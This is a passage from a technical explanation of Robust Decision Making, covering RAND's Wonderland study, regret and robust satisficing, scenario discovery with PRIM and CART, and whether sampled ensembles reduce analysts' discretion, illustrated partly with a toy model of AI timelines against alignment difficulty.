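None of the 16 fixed policies was robust. Modest ones did too little in the futures that most needed action, and aggressive ones wasted money in futures where the problem largely solved itself. The team therefore added adaptive strategies. One of these, No Increase, requires decoupling to keep pace with economic growth in both regions after 2010, and policymakers do whatever is needed to meet that target. It looked robust on the same map. The computer then ran 500 directed searches and found a future in which cleaner production costs the South about ten times as much as in the past, while nature can absorb far more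 pollution than it receives today. Meeting the target in that future wrecks the South's economy. No Increase scores −7 per cent and the best alternative scores 6, a regret of 13 points. This future is extreme, but it resembles what opponents of strict environmental rules say they fear.

The next strategy, Safety Valve, keeps the same targets but relaxes them whenever the yearly cost exceeds 1 per cent of a region's output. In its worst future, which had a regret of 8 points, people are very sensitive to environmental damage, and repeated epidemics devastate the South while its leaders, who place no value on health, do nothing. Lempert and colleagues call this future perverse. They point out that participants in a real exercise might throw it out, correct how the model represents future leaders, or add public health policies to the list of levers. People have to make these judgements once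 the computer has found such a future.

### How likely would failure have to be?

The team did not try to repair Safety Valve again. It drew 5,000 futures by Latin hypercube sampling and kept the 2,278 in which both regions' 2050 populations looked plausible. This rule, which people had chosen, removed more than half of the computer-generated futures. Safety Valve had a regret of more than 2 points in 51 of the remaining futures.

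The best strategy in these 51 futures, on average, was one with looser targets that policymakers must meet at any cost. The team asked how likely the failures would have to be before this alternative became the better choice. Let φ be the odds of any one failing future relative to any one of the other 2,227. The expected regret of a strategy is then

(2,227 × *E*<sub>S</sub> + φ × 51 × *E*<sub>F</sub>) / (2,227 + φ × 51),

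where *E*<sub>S</sub> is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve succeeds and *E*<sub>F</sub> its average regret in those where Safety Valve fails. The two strategies break even when φ is almost 10. In more familiar terms, policymakers should keep Safety Valve unless they think the 51 failures together have a probability of about 18 per cent or more. People who could never agree on distributions for 43 inputs may well agree on which side of 18 per cent they stand.

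RAND colleagues who stood in for the public then suggested surprises, including an epidemic and a change in human values. A technological breakthrough mattered most. When the ensemble included breakthroughs, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the break-even odds fell to about 5, or a total probability of about 12 per cent.

Minimax regret would have led to a different choice. The team compared Safety Valve with four target-based strategies over 5,000 sampled futures, and No Increase had the lowest maximum regret of the five. But No Increase had high regret in many more futures than a strategy with no near-term targets. It had also done worse than Safety Valve in the directed searches, with a worst case of 13 points against 8. The sample and the searches were not set up identically, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any rule that depends on a single worst future,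 because the result can change with how thoroughly someone searches for that future.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated a method in which each failure leads to a better strategy. They offered no policy advice based on these results. Wonderland has no schools, for example, so nobody could test education as a policy or count it as a benefit.

### Later versions of the method

In 2003 the analysts looked for weak spots on coloured maps of two inputs at a time and in single worst cases. Such maps can hide the effects of the other 41 inputs, and a worst case can be unrepresentative, as Safety Valve's arguably was. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006) instead identified clusters of futures in which a candidate strategy is vulnerable, then weighed what decision makers would give up by hedging against each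 cluster. They wrote that the purpose of RDM is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider, and that it does not determine the best strategy.

The clusters can serve as scenarios in the older sense, since people can name them and tell stories about them, but here the stories are written after the test and describe its results. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied the approach to water management in California, using statistical analysis of many model runs to identify the futures that mattered most to the choice of plan.

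Other researchers have changed how candidate strategies are generated. In the original method people propose them, so a good strategy that nobody thinks of is never tested. *On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three variants in which an algorithm searches for promising strategies. The first searches for strategies that do well in a single reference future, then tests them over the ensemble. The second searches over several chosen futures, and the third looks for robustness across many futures from the start. All three need a model that represents the levers in enough detail for an algorithm to recombine them.

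### How RDM differs from Monte Carlo forecasting

Monte Carlo forecasting also runs a model thousands of times with different inputs. The forecaster first gives each input a probability distribution, and the computer draws likelier values more often. If a dam overflows in 3 per cent of the runs, the forecaster reports a 3 per cent chance of overflow. Some forecasters also use Latin hypercube sampling, so the sampling technique does not distinguish the two methods.

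An RDM analyst spreads the futures out to cover the ranges, without claiming that they are equally likely. Safety Valve failed in 51 of 2,278 futures, or 2.2 per cent, but that is not its probability of failing. In the small example above, if the analyst drew thousands of futures from the two ranges, pollution per person would rise in about half of them. If the analyst raised the upper limit for growth from 5 to 10 per cent, it would rise in about three-quarters, although nothing in the world would have changed. Analysts may even sample extra futures from the regions where a strategy fails, as Lempert and colleagues suggest, to understand the failures better. This deliberately raises the share of failures, and a forecaster who did the same would have to correct for it before reporting a probability.

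The two methods also suit different situations. Engineers with a century of flood records would throw away good information if they refused to use probabilities. RDM's developers agree that when the risks are well understood, analysts should look for the strategy that performs best on average.

### The case for leaving probabilities until last

Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on probabilities, so anyone who dislikes an analysis's conclusion can reject the probabilities it started from. Lempert and colleagues add that subjective probabilities are a poor way to express what people know about dozens of interdependent inputs. An expert may have useful opinions about economic growth and birth rates but no clear idea of how likely each combination is. The analysts therefore look for a good strategy first, and only then ask about the few probabilities on which the choice still depends.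 They describe this order as consistent with Bayesian theory, the standard account of reasoning with probabilities, but the reverse of usual Bayesian practice.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an earlier example. Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of inputs. They then mapped which policy was better under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The mixture was better than taxes alone when both probabilities were moderate or high. The same map shows that taxes alone would suit a reader who puts both probabilities near zero.

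RDM's developers often recommend making the final choice by a rule that philosophers call *robust satisficing*. To satisfice is to seek a good-enough outcome instead of the best possible one. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose choosing the option that gives a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. They offer this as an alternative to the orthodox rule of maximising expected utility, in which one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.

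### The objection from expected utility

Defenders of the orthodox rule think poor evidence is no reason to abandon it. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises people facing climate change to stick with expected value and estimate the probabilities as well as they can. The usual reply is that a policy can be ideal on someone's best guess and catastrophic on other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. If a policy is ideal when disaster has a 5 per cent chance and terrible when it has a 20 per cent chance, and nobody can tell which figure is right, it seems reckless to bet on 5 per cent.

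But Broome's side can answer that someone who takes the 20 per cent estimate seriously should already have allowed for it. If the two estimates deserve equal weight, the person's overall probability is 12.5 per cent, and the orthodox rule applies to that figure. To reject this answer, RDM's supporters have to say that the evidence doesn't justify any particular weights either.

This raises a problem that Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously. Robust satisficing may implicitly rely on probabilities. To say that a strategy succeeds across the "widest" set of futures, someone needs a way to measure the size of a set, and the simplest is to count the futures in it. If every good-enough outcome has a value of 1, every other outcome has a value of 0, and all futures are equally likely, then Safety Valve's expected value is 2,227 divided by 2,278, or about 0.98, which is also the share of futures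 in which it succeeds. Choosing the strategy with the most successes is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities and a crude scale of values, on which a narrow miss scores the same as a catastrophe.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a defence for analysts who compare strategies over a set of probability estimates instead of a set of futures. Thin evidence may support the whole set of estimates without any one of them being correct, in which case the share that favours a strategy isn't the probability of anything. They are unsure how many readers this will persuade. It also doesn't help most RDM studies, which count futures, because exactly one future will come true.

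This objection applies less to the final step of the 2003 study, because the team did not choose Safety Valve simply by counting successes. It told policymakers how likely failure would have to be for them to change their minds, and a follower of Broome could use that answer directly. But the 18 per cent figure assumes that the 51 failures are all as likely as one another, and that the same is true of the 2,227 successes. Lempert and colleagues note that analysts could use other weights. Leaving probabilities until last seems a sound way to organise the work, since it shows which ones matter, but it is much harder to defend making the final choice without them.

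### Good enough, and compared with what?

Counting successes means counting the futures in which a strategy is good enough, but an analyst could instead count those in which it is the best. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this choice to voting. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone. The mixture wins. If the ballot instead offers two slightly different mixtures and their supporters split evenly, taxes alone wins with 40 per cent, against 30 per cent for each mixture. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture would also approve of the other, so a mixture would still win.

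Strategies can be compared by treating each future as a voter. Counting the futures in which each strategy ranks first penalises any strategy that has similar ones on the list, and analysts can divide one policy into as many versions as they like. Counting the futures in which a strategy does well enough avoids this problem, but only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which other strategies are listed. A standard based on regret does depend on them. In the government's choice between acting early and waiting, adding a crash programme that the rule would never select reversed the recommendation. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, such as a minimum income per person.

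Their second reason concerns catastrophes. If every available strategy ends with an uninhabitable planet, every strategy has zero regret, yet nobody would call the outcome satisfactory. Under a fixed threshold, it counts as a failure.

A fixed threshold can also hide useful information. In Safety Valve's worst future, the best strategy scored −2 per cent and Safety Valve scored −10 per cent. With a threshold of zero, both simply count as failures, which hides an 8-point difference that a government would care about a great deal. Lempert and colleagues favour regret because decision makers want a choice that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives they had. An analyst can calculate both regret and performance against a fixed threshold from the same runs with almost no extra work. If the two measures identify different futures as failures, someone still has to decide which set of failures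 the next strategy should aim to reduce.

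## Scenario discovery and the description of failures

Testing a strategy over an ensemble produces a table in which each row is a future, with the values of its inputs and a label for success or failure. For Safety Valve, the table had 2,278 rows and 43 inputs, and 51 of the rows were failures. Hardly anyone could see what the failures have in common by reading such a table, so in scenario discovery an algorithm looks for a few simple conditions on the inputs that pick out most of the failures.

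The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher designed it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) to find regions of a database where some quantity is much higher than its average, and tried it on scientific and commercial data. Researchers at RAND adapted it by setting that quantity to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average over a region is the share of its futures that fail.

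### An example with two inputs

Suppose a model of AI has only two uncertain inputs. The timeline, *T*, is the number of years until AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Alignment difficulty, *D*, is measured in years of research at today's pace. The computer samples *T* evenly from 2 to 22 and *D* evenly from 0 to 20, independently of each other. Strategy A is to carry on at today's pace, which produces one research-year a year. It fails when *D* is greater than *T*, because this AI then arrives before the research is finished.

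On a chart with *T* along the bottom and *D* up the side, the futures fill a square of 20 by 20 years. The failures fill a triangle in its top left corner, where timelines are short and alignment is hard. The triangle's two shorter sides are each 18 years long, so its area is 162 out of 400. Strategy A therefore fails in 40.5 per cent of futures, or 405 in an ensemble of 1,000 evenly spread ones.

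One condition, *D* greater than *T*, describes every failure exactly, so no algorithm is needed here. The example is useful for checking how close PRIM comes to the right answer, which the analyst doesn't know in advance in a real model with dozens of inputs.

### How PRIM finds a box

PRIM describes failures with a *box*, a set of lower and upper limits on some of the inputs. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle on the chart.

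1. Label every run as a failure or a success.
2. Start with a box that contains the whole ensemble.
3. For each input, try removing a thin slice from the bottom of its range, then one from the top. A slice usually holds 5 or 10 per cent of the futures still in the box.
4. Keep the cut that leaves the highest density, meaning the share of the futures in the box that are failures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the box holds very few futures, often 5 per cent of the ensemble.
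6. Try pasting thin slices back onto each side, and stop when the next one would lower the density.

In the example, PRIM has four possible first cuts.

| Slice removed (5% of futures) | Density of the remaining box |
|---|---|
| Shortest timelines, *T* from 2 to 3 | 38.0% |
| Longest timelines, *T* from 21 to 22 | 42.6% |
| Easiest alignment, *D* from 0 to 1 | 42.6% |
| Hardest alignment, *D* from 19 to 20 | 38.0% |

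Cutting the futures with the longest timelines is as good as cutting those with the easiest alignment, because neither group contains a failure. PRIM makes one of these cuts and later the other. After four cuts, the box still contains every failure, and failures make up 49.7 per cent of its futures. Each cut after that removes some failures along with the successes. After 23 cuts, the box holds about 31 per cent of all the futures, and 93 per cent of those are failures.

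The method is "patient" because each cut is small. At 5 per cent per cut, PRIM needs about 58 cuts to reduce the ensemble to a twentieth of its size, so later cuts can make up for a poor one. An algorithm that halved the data each time would get there in four or five cuts, and one bad early choice would ruin the result. R-universe's *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, the manual for one version of the software, describes the slice size as a control on this patience, with smaller slices making the method more patient.

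Pasting corrects cuts that went too far. Suppose PRIM has reached a box with *T* up to 8 and *D* of at least 10. Every future in this box fails, but so does every future with *T* up to 8 and *D* between 8 and 10. Pasting that strip back raises the box's share of all failures from 37 to 44 per cent and leaves the density at 100 per cent.

PRIM can't take a thin slice off yes-or-no inputs, like the nine parameters of the Centre for Future Generations. It has to remove all the futures with one of the answers, which may be half the ensemble. Suppose that removing 500 of 1,000 futures raises the density by 10 percentage points, while trimming 50 futures off the timeline raises it by 2.1. The rule in step 4 selects the big cut, although the small one gains twice as much for each future removed. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*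 (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) tested a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of futures removed. In 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain inputs, some of them categories, the new rule found purer and more complete boxes. When every input was continuous, the two rules gave almost identical results.

### Coverage, density and interpretability

PRIM doesn't produce a single answer. It leaves a series of boxes, from the whole ensemble down to a small and very pure one, and the analyst picks from the series. Two numbers guide the choice:

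coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures in the ensemble

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

A box with low coverage misses many failures, and a box with low density includes many futures in which the strategy works. The table compares three boxes for strategy A, with their limits rounded to whole years.

| Box | Futures inside (of 1,000) | Failures inside (of 405) | Density | Coverage |
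|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* up to 10, *D* from 10 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 49.4% |
| *T* up to 12, *D* from 8 | 300 | 280 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| *T* up to 14, *D* from 6 | 420 | 340 | 81.0% | 84.0% |

The second box adds 100 futures to the first, 80 of them failures, and the third adds another 120, only 60 of them failures. Whether to use the third box depends on what the description is for. A government that would start an expensive emergency programme as soon as the world seemed to be inside the box would want high density, to avoid false alarms. A government that wants to know whether it can safely rely on strategy A would care more about coverage.

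Like Safety Valve's 2.2 per cent, a density of 93.3 per cent is a share of sampled futures, not a probability of failure.

Low coverage is easy to overlook once the box has a name. Officials who call the second box "short timelines, hard alignment" may conclude that strategy A is safe when AI is more than 12 years away, although a fifth of all failures occur in futures with longer timelines and even harder alignment. Outside the box, strategy A fails in 18 per cent of futures.

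The third consideration is interpretability, or how easily people can understand and use the description. Lempert asks whether the scenarios and driving forces are few enough to grasp. Analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs that each box restricts. But in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) point out that researchers haven't agreed on what interpretability is or how to measure it. They cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with conditions on two or three uncertainties. Counting conditions is a crude measure because it ignores whether people understand the inputs. All three boxes for strategy A have two conditions, but so would a box that restricts two technical inputs no official has heard of.

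The three aims conflict. Adding conditions to a box can raise density, and adding boxes can raise coverage, but either change can make the result harder to explain. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, a talk on the software he wrote for RAND's version of PRIM, Bryant (2009) concludes that no general formula can combine the three aims into one score. The software therefore shows the analyst many candidate boxes and the trade-offs of each.

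### The renewable energy study

The standard demonstration of scenario discovery is Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking inside the box* (2010). It examined a proposal that the United States should get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to identify the conditions under which the policy would cost too much.

The simulation came from an earlier RAND project described in Lempert (2008), *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions*. The model balances supply and demand in 2025 in the markets for electricity and motor fuel, which are linked because both can use biomass (plant material). It calculates what renewable energy would cost at each level of use, replaces fossil fuel with it until the target is met, and then calculates the new prices and how far consumers cut back in response. The US Energy Information Administration had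 estimated that the policy would raise spending on motor fuel by $68 billion, from a baseline of $496 billion. RAND's runs showed that this increase could vary widely with assumptions about technologies not yet on the market.

For the 2010 study, the computer drew 882 futures by Latin hypercube sampling from the ranges of nine inputs. The policy's cost was unacceptably high in 89 of them. The data are public, and *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software developed at Delft University of Technology, repeats the analysis with the same 10 per cent slices. Its figures differ slightly from the published ones because the two programs choose cuts a little differently. The box that matches Bryant and Lempert's choice has four conditions.

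| Input | Range sampled | Limits of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | Up to 756 |
| Price elasticity of demand for transport | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.2 |
| Price of biomass once the cheap supply runs out ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | From 150 |
| Cost of producing biofuel ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | From 73 |

The box contains 87 futures, of which 67 are failures, a density of 77.0 per cent. Those 67 make up 75.3 per cent of all failures, which is the box's coverage. The policy becomes too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative supply is expensive, and drivers hardly reduce their consumption as prices rise. An elasticity of −0.3, for example, means that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts demand by about 3 per cent. The fourth condition adds little to this explanation, since it excludes only the cheapest twelfth of the range.

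The box places no limits on the other five inputs, which include the biofuel yield per ton of biomass and the behaviour of oil supply. People who disagree about those inputs can therefore still agree on roughly when the policy performs poorly, at least in this model. A team writing scenarios by hand might well have built them around the price of oil.

The last box in PRIM's series has a density of 100 per cent, but it contains only 45 of the 89 failures and restricts six inputs. After setting the chosen box aside, the tutorial looks for a second one among the remaining failures. The best candidate has a density of only about 35 per cent, so the tutorial leaves those failures unexplained. They may have several causes or lie just outside the chosen box.

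A description like this helps people redesign the policy. Lempert's team considered variants that would count energy efficiency towards the target, lift limits on ethanol from maize, or include a safety valve. But the description is only as reliable as the model. Lempert notes that the simulation is a snapshot of 2025 and leaves out incentives to develop new technology. Supporters hoped the policy would create a market for such technology, so they could argue that the runs leave out one of its main benefits.

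### Testing the conditions

PRIM can include a condition by chance, particularly when the ensemble is small. Analysts use two checks for this, and the renewable energy data show that the checks can disagree.

The first check is resampling, which repeats the PRIM analysis on random samples of the runs and counts how often each input ends up with a limit. In the tutorial's ten repetitions, the supply of cheap biomass, the elasticity of demand and the price of further biomass had limits every time. The cost of producing biofuel had a limit in nine repetitions, and no other input had one in more than two.

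The second is a significance test for each condition. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) describes it as a one-sided binomial test. Without its fourth condition, on production cost, the renewable energy box would contain 95 futures, of which 68, or 71.6 per cent, are failures. If production cost were unrelated to failure, each of the 87 futures that satisfy the condition would have a 71.6 per cent chance of being a failure, and 67 or more failures would occur about 16 per cent of the time. That is too often to rule out chance, so the tutorial drops the condition. The final box has three conditions, a density of 71.6 per cent and a coverage of 76.4 per cent.

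An analyst who trusted the resampling would have kept the condition and could have defended that choice. Dropping it simplifies the box and brings in one more failure, but also seven more successes.

The significance test gives *quasi-p-values*, which are weaker evidence than ordinary p-values. PRIM has already searched for the limits that give the highest density, so even an irrelevant input may appear to matter. The result also depends on the number of runs. With ten times as many runs and the same proportions, the probability would fall from 16 per cent to well below 1 per cent, and the condition would pass easily even though it would improve the description no more than it does now.

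### CART, the main alternative

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), an older method that divides the whole ensemble into groups. CART splits the futures in two at one value of one input, then splits each part again, and so on. At each step it chooses the split that most reduces *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed the groups are. If a share *p* of the futures in a group are failures, the group's impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when all or none of the futures are failures and 0.5 when half are.

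For strategy A, the impurity of the whole ensemble is 0.48. The best first split is very close to *T* = 12. Below that, 65 per cent of futures are failures, and above it 16 per cent are, which lowers the average impurity to 0.36. This one CART split divides the ensemble in half, while PRIM's first cut removed a twentieth of it.

RAND compared PRIM and CART in *Comparing Algorithms for Scenario Discovery* (Lempert, Bryant and Bankes, 2008). The researchers generated data in which the failures filled known shapes, barrels that tapered or intersected, and checked how well each algorithm recovered them with three inputs and with ten. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's summary, neither method was superior. PRIM sometimes restricted too many inputs or put two separate groups of failures into one box, though an analyst could often correct this by hand. CART ran without an analyst's guidance but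 could produce too many boxes to interpret, and some were lopsided in ways that the true shapes were not.

In the example, *T* and *D* matter equally to strategy A, and a split at *D* = 10 would be as good as the one at *T* = 12. The lopsidedness arises because CART has to choose one of them first, and each later split applies only within one of the two halves. An official who saw the finished tree might think the timeline was the more important input.

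On the renewable energy data, CART divides the futures into eight boxes. The best box restricts only the elasticity of demand and the price of further biomass, and has a density of 64 per cent and a coverage of 61 per cent. PRIM's box with three conditions has higher density and coverage. Both methods select those two inputs, which is some evidence that the inputs matter in the model and that their selection is not a quirk of one algorithm.

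CART has an advantage when the analyst wants to sort futures into more than two types. PRIM needs yes-or-no labels, so the analyst has to run it separately for each type, and the resulting boxes can overlap. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen took 286 runs of a world economic model, sorted into five types of future, and tried CART, PRIM, and a version of PRIM that uses Gini impurity. Each method explained some types well and others badly, so they suggest using all three and combining the results.

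### Why boxes fit diagonal boundaries badly

All of these boxes have sides parallel to the axes of the chart, because each condition limits only one input. The line between success and failure for strategy A is diagonal, so its failures form a right-angled triangle. A rectangle inside such a triangle can cover at most half of it, so no box with a density of 100 per cent can cover more than half of strategy A's failures. The best such box has *T* of 11 or less and *D* of 11 or more.

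Adding boxes raises coverage slowly. The best pure box leaves two smaller triangles of failures, and the largest rectangle in each covers half of that triangle. Three boxes therefore reach a coverage of 75 per cent, and it takes seven to reach 87.5 per cent. Together they form a staircase along the diagonal, which takes far longer to describe than the rule "*D* is greater than *T*". A single box also covers less when failure depends on more inputs. If failure depended on the sum of three inputs in the same way, the best pure box would cover 22 per cent of the failures, and with four inputs it would cover 9 per cent.

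Diagonal boundaries are probably common in practice. A policy often fails because one quantity exceeds another, such as demand exceeding supply or costs exceeding a budget, and both quantities may be uncertain.

### Rotated axes and other repairs

The simplest repair is to add the gap between difficulty and timeline, *D* − *T*, to the algorithm's inputs. The single condition that this gap is above zero then has a density and a coverage of 100 per cent. This works only when somebody already suspects which combination matters.

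A technique called PCA-PRIM looks for such combinations automatically. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a set of points is most and least spread out, rotates the axes to match, and then runs PRIM as usual. Among strategy A's failures, longer timelines go with harder alignment, so the points are most spread out along the diagonal and least spread out across it. The direction across the diagonal is *D* − *T*, so the method would find the right condition.

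The drawback is that people have to understand the new axes. *D* − *T* is easy to explain because both quantities are in years, and the gap is the amount of research left undone. A weighted sum of economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk has no such plain meaning. Ter Horst and colleagues add that PCA-PRIM works poorly with categorical inputs, and that it rotates all the data by the same angle, so it can't follow a boundary whose direction varies from place to place.

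Another option is logistic regression, which estimates the chance of failure from a weighted sum of the inputs. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a lecture from the university course CEVE 421/521, lists familiarity among the method's strengths and the assumption of a straight boundary as its weakness. Strategy A's boundary is straight, so the method would suit it well. But it produces a formula, so an analyst who wants a scenario to discuss still has to derive one from it.

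Decision trees can also make slanted splits. Ter Horst and colleagues tested one such algorithm, HHCART(D), against PRIM and CART on a rectangle turned by 45 degrees and a barbell made of two discs joined by a narrow bar. Each shape had 10,000 points and a slightly blurred edge.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
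| Rotated rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rotated rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted splits did slightly better than PRIM on the rectangle, but they broke it into two regions with hard-to-read rules, when four straight lines would have described it perfectly. The algorithm never found those lines because it tries only a limited set of directions and takes the split that looks best at each step. On the barbell, it covered more of the shape than PRIM did but at a lower density, and it needed four conditions that each combined both inputs. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery. The test is small, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand to balance coverage and density, so it is better evidence about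 this algorithm than about slanted rules in general.

Other repairs deal with how PRIM searches. PRIM always makes the cut that looks best at the moment, so it can miss a better box that a worse-looking cut would have led to. At other times, all the cuts look equally good. If failures filled two opposite quarters of the chart, for instance, every first cut would leave the density at exactly 50 per cent. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, address these problems by running PRIM many times on randomly altered versions of the data and drawing on all the resulting boxes. The result depends less on any one series of cuts, but the sides of each box are still parallel to the axes, so diagonals remain a problem.

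Kwakkel objects that PRIM and CART each optimize a single measure, density for PRIM and impurity for CART, when the analyst wants coverage, density and simplicity together. He proposes searching for boxes that do well on all three. Such a search can find boxes that PRIM would miss, but a more thorough search also has more chances to fit chance patterns in the sample. Few of these improvements have caught on. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the main exception is the rule that accounts for how many futures a cut removes, which spread because the most widely used software made it the default.

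## Which of the analyst's choices an ensemble removes

The way analysts build and search an ensemble suggests an argument that it reduces their discretion:

1. Whoever picks five futures can favour one of the options, knowingly or not.
2. A sampler combines input values without regard to any strategy.
3. A stated rule then finds the futures in which a strategy fails.
4. The analyst therefore has less room to shape the verdict.

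The premises are mostly true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "less room" means.

### How a choice of futures can favour an option

*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* describes an organisation that had to choose among six programmes. A graph of expected returns ranked one first, but it relied on assumptions about consumer taste, exchange rates, oil prices and much else over the next 7 to 12 years. Anyone could easily think of a plausible scenario in which a different programme would do better. Each programme had champions with their own beliefs about the future. If one of these champions had written the test futures, that person's favourite would probably have won, even if they had been honest.

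In RAND's 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues call the choice of a few scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". They note that the Global Scenarios Group laid out its futures to argue for particular actions. *Barbarization* was the future to avoid, *Conventional Worlds* might slide into it, and only *Great Transition* was reliably safe. A policy of changing people's values was always likely to look good when tested against those three futures.

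An analyst can also slant a set without intending to. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred stories about one dramatic event to stories of slow, cumulative change. Writers with this preference will tend to leave out futures in which problems build up gradually, so policies against such problems will seem less useful than they are.

Two scenario writers may start from the same assumptions and still disagree about the consequences. In *How Personal Judgment Influences Scenario Development*, Metzger, Rounsevell and colleagues (2010) wrote two scenarios for rural Europe in 2030, one with strong public intervention and one with free markets, and found plausible mechanisms that could make either turn out well or badly. For example, two earlier European studies had assumed that farmers would abandon much of the less productive land if governments abolished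 subsidies. But when New Zealand abolished its subsidies in 1984, its farmers diversified and cut their costs after a difficult start, and they abandoned little land. If a scenario writer thinks of only one of these mechanisms, that largely determines whether subsidies seem worth keeping.

Writers may disagree about what their own scenarios mean. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which RAND researchers prepared for the European Environment Agency, reviews 52 studies and mentions a Dutch project whose members interpreted the scenario axes in three contradictory ways. They never resolved the disagreement and published several reports that treated the axes differently. The review also warns that claims that a future is inconsistent can be "highly subjective". The Centre for Future Generations relied partly on such claims to reject 302 combinations.

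The people who pick the futures clearly can favour an option, which is all the premise requires, but this evidence doesn't show that hand-picked sets usually favour one. Published rules and outside reviewers can catch a slanted choice, as they did when experts told the centre that an arms race might end in a stand-off.

### What the sampler and the search rule can't favour

A program that draws a Latin hypercube sample needs only the parameter ranges and the number of futures. It takes no information about the strategies as input, so it can't leave out combinations because they would count against one of them. This is an advantage over hand-picking, which left the UK government's 2023 set of scenarios without a future in which AI is both open and safe.

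Sampling still isn't completely neutral. Analysts have to assume a range for each input, and they usually also assume that the inputs vary independently. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of the Colorado River basin, different assumptions changed which water users looked most robust. Analysts can also remove futures after sampling, as Lempert and colleagues did with those that had implausible populations.

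A directed search, by contrast, targets a particular strategy. This tests the strategy harder, but an analyst who ran 500 searches against a rival strategy and none against a favourite would make the favourite look safer. A fair comparison needs the same search effort against each strategy.

A sampler also cannot produce a kind of event that the model doesn't contain. The European Environment Agency's review cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which none of the model-based exercises included surprises. All but one of the exercises that did include them relied on intuition rather than a formal process. The comparison is old and did not test robust decision making, but the 2003 study had the same limitation, since its ensemble included a technological breakthrough only after RAND colleagues had thought of it.

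The search rule also does not favor any particular winner. Given the same labels and settings, a PRIM program finds the same series of boxes whoever runs it. But an analyst decides which futures to label as failures before the search and picks one box from the series afterward.

### Fewer choices, checkable choices and less influential choices

An ensemble removes the analyst's choice of individual futures, which is the most obvious opportunity to favour an option. But it doesn't obviously leave the analyst with fewer choices overall. The analyst must choose a model, the inputs and their ranges, the number of runs, a failure threshold, a way to summarise thousands of results, the algorithm's settings and a box. Counting choices is a crude comparison, though, since someone who writes a story makes a small judgement in nearly every sentence.

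Ensembles have a clear advantage over hand-picked futures in letting other people see the analyst's choices and try different ones. The data from Bryant and Lempert's renewable energy study are public, so a later tutorial could repeat the analysis and drop one of the four conditions. The software library *rapid.robustness.analysis package* has functions that show how the ranking of options changes under a different set of scenarios or a different measure of robustness. A critic with the results of the runs can find out in minutes whether a disputed choice matters.

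Hand-picked sets can be open to inspection too. The Centre for Future Generations published its code, so readers can see that one rule rejects the futures the team meant to keep. But seven staff members rated the policies using their own judgement. They might have given different ratings with another five scenarios, and the only way to find out is to ask them again.

But openness helps only if the analyst releases the model and somebody has the time and skill to examine it. Few officials could check a simulation with 43 inputs, whereas almost anyone can object to a story. Publishing a choice also makes it more likely that someone will notice and object, but doesn't make the choice any less influential.

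Finally, "less discretion" could mean that each choice has less effect on the verdict. Whether this is true of the choice to include a particular future depends on how the analyst compares strategies. Suppose one strategy has an average regret of 22 over 1,000 futures and a largest regret of 90, while another has an average of 8 and a largest of 10. Adding one future in which the second strategy has a regret of 95 raises its average by less than 0.1, but reverses the verdict if the analyst compares largest regrets. Minimax regret is therefore as sensitive to a single future in an ensemble of 1,000 as in a set of five.

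### Strategy B and the choice of a summary statistic

The model with two inputs, the timeline *T* and alignment difficulty *D*, shows how much can depend on the remaining choices. Strategy A continues research at today's pace. Strategy B doubles that pace at a cost of 10. If the research isn't finished when the AI arrives, the loss is 100 under either strategy.

Strategy B fails only when *D* is more than twice *T*, which happens in 16 per cent of futures, whereas strategy A fails in 40.5 per cent.

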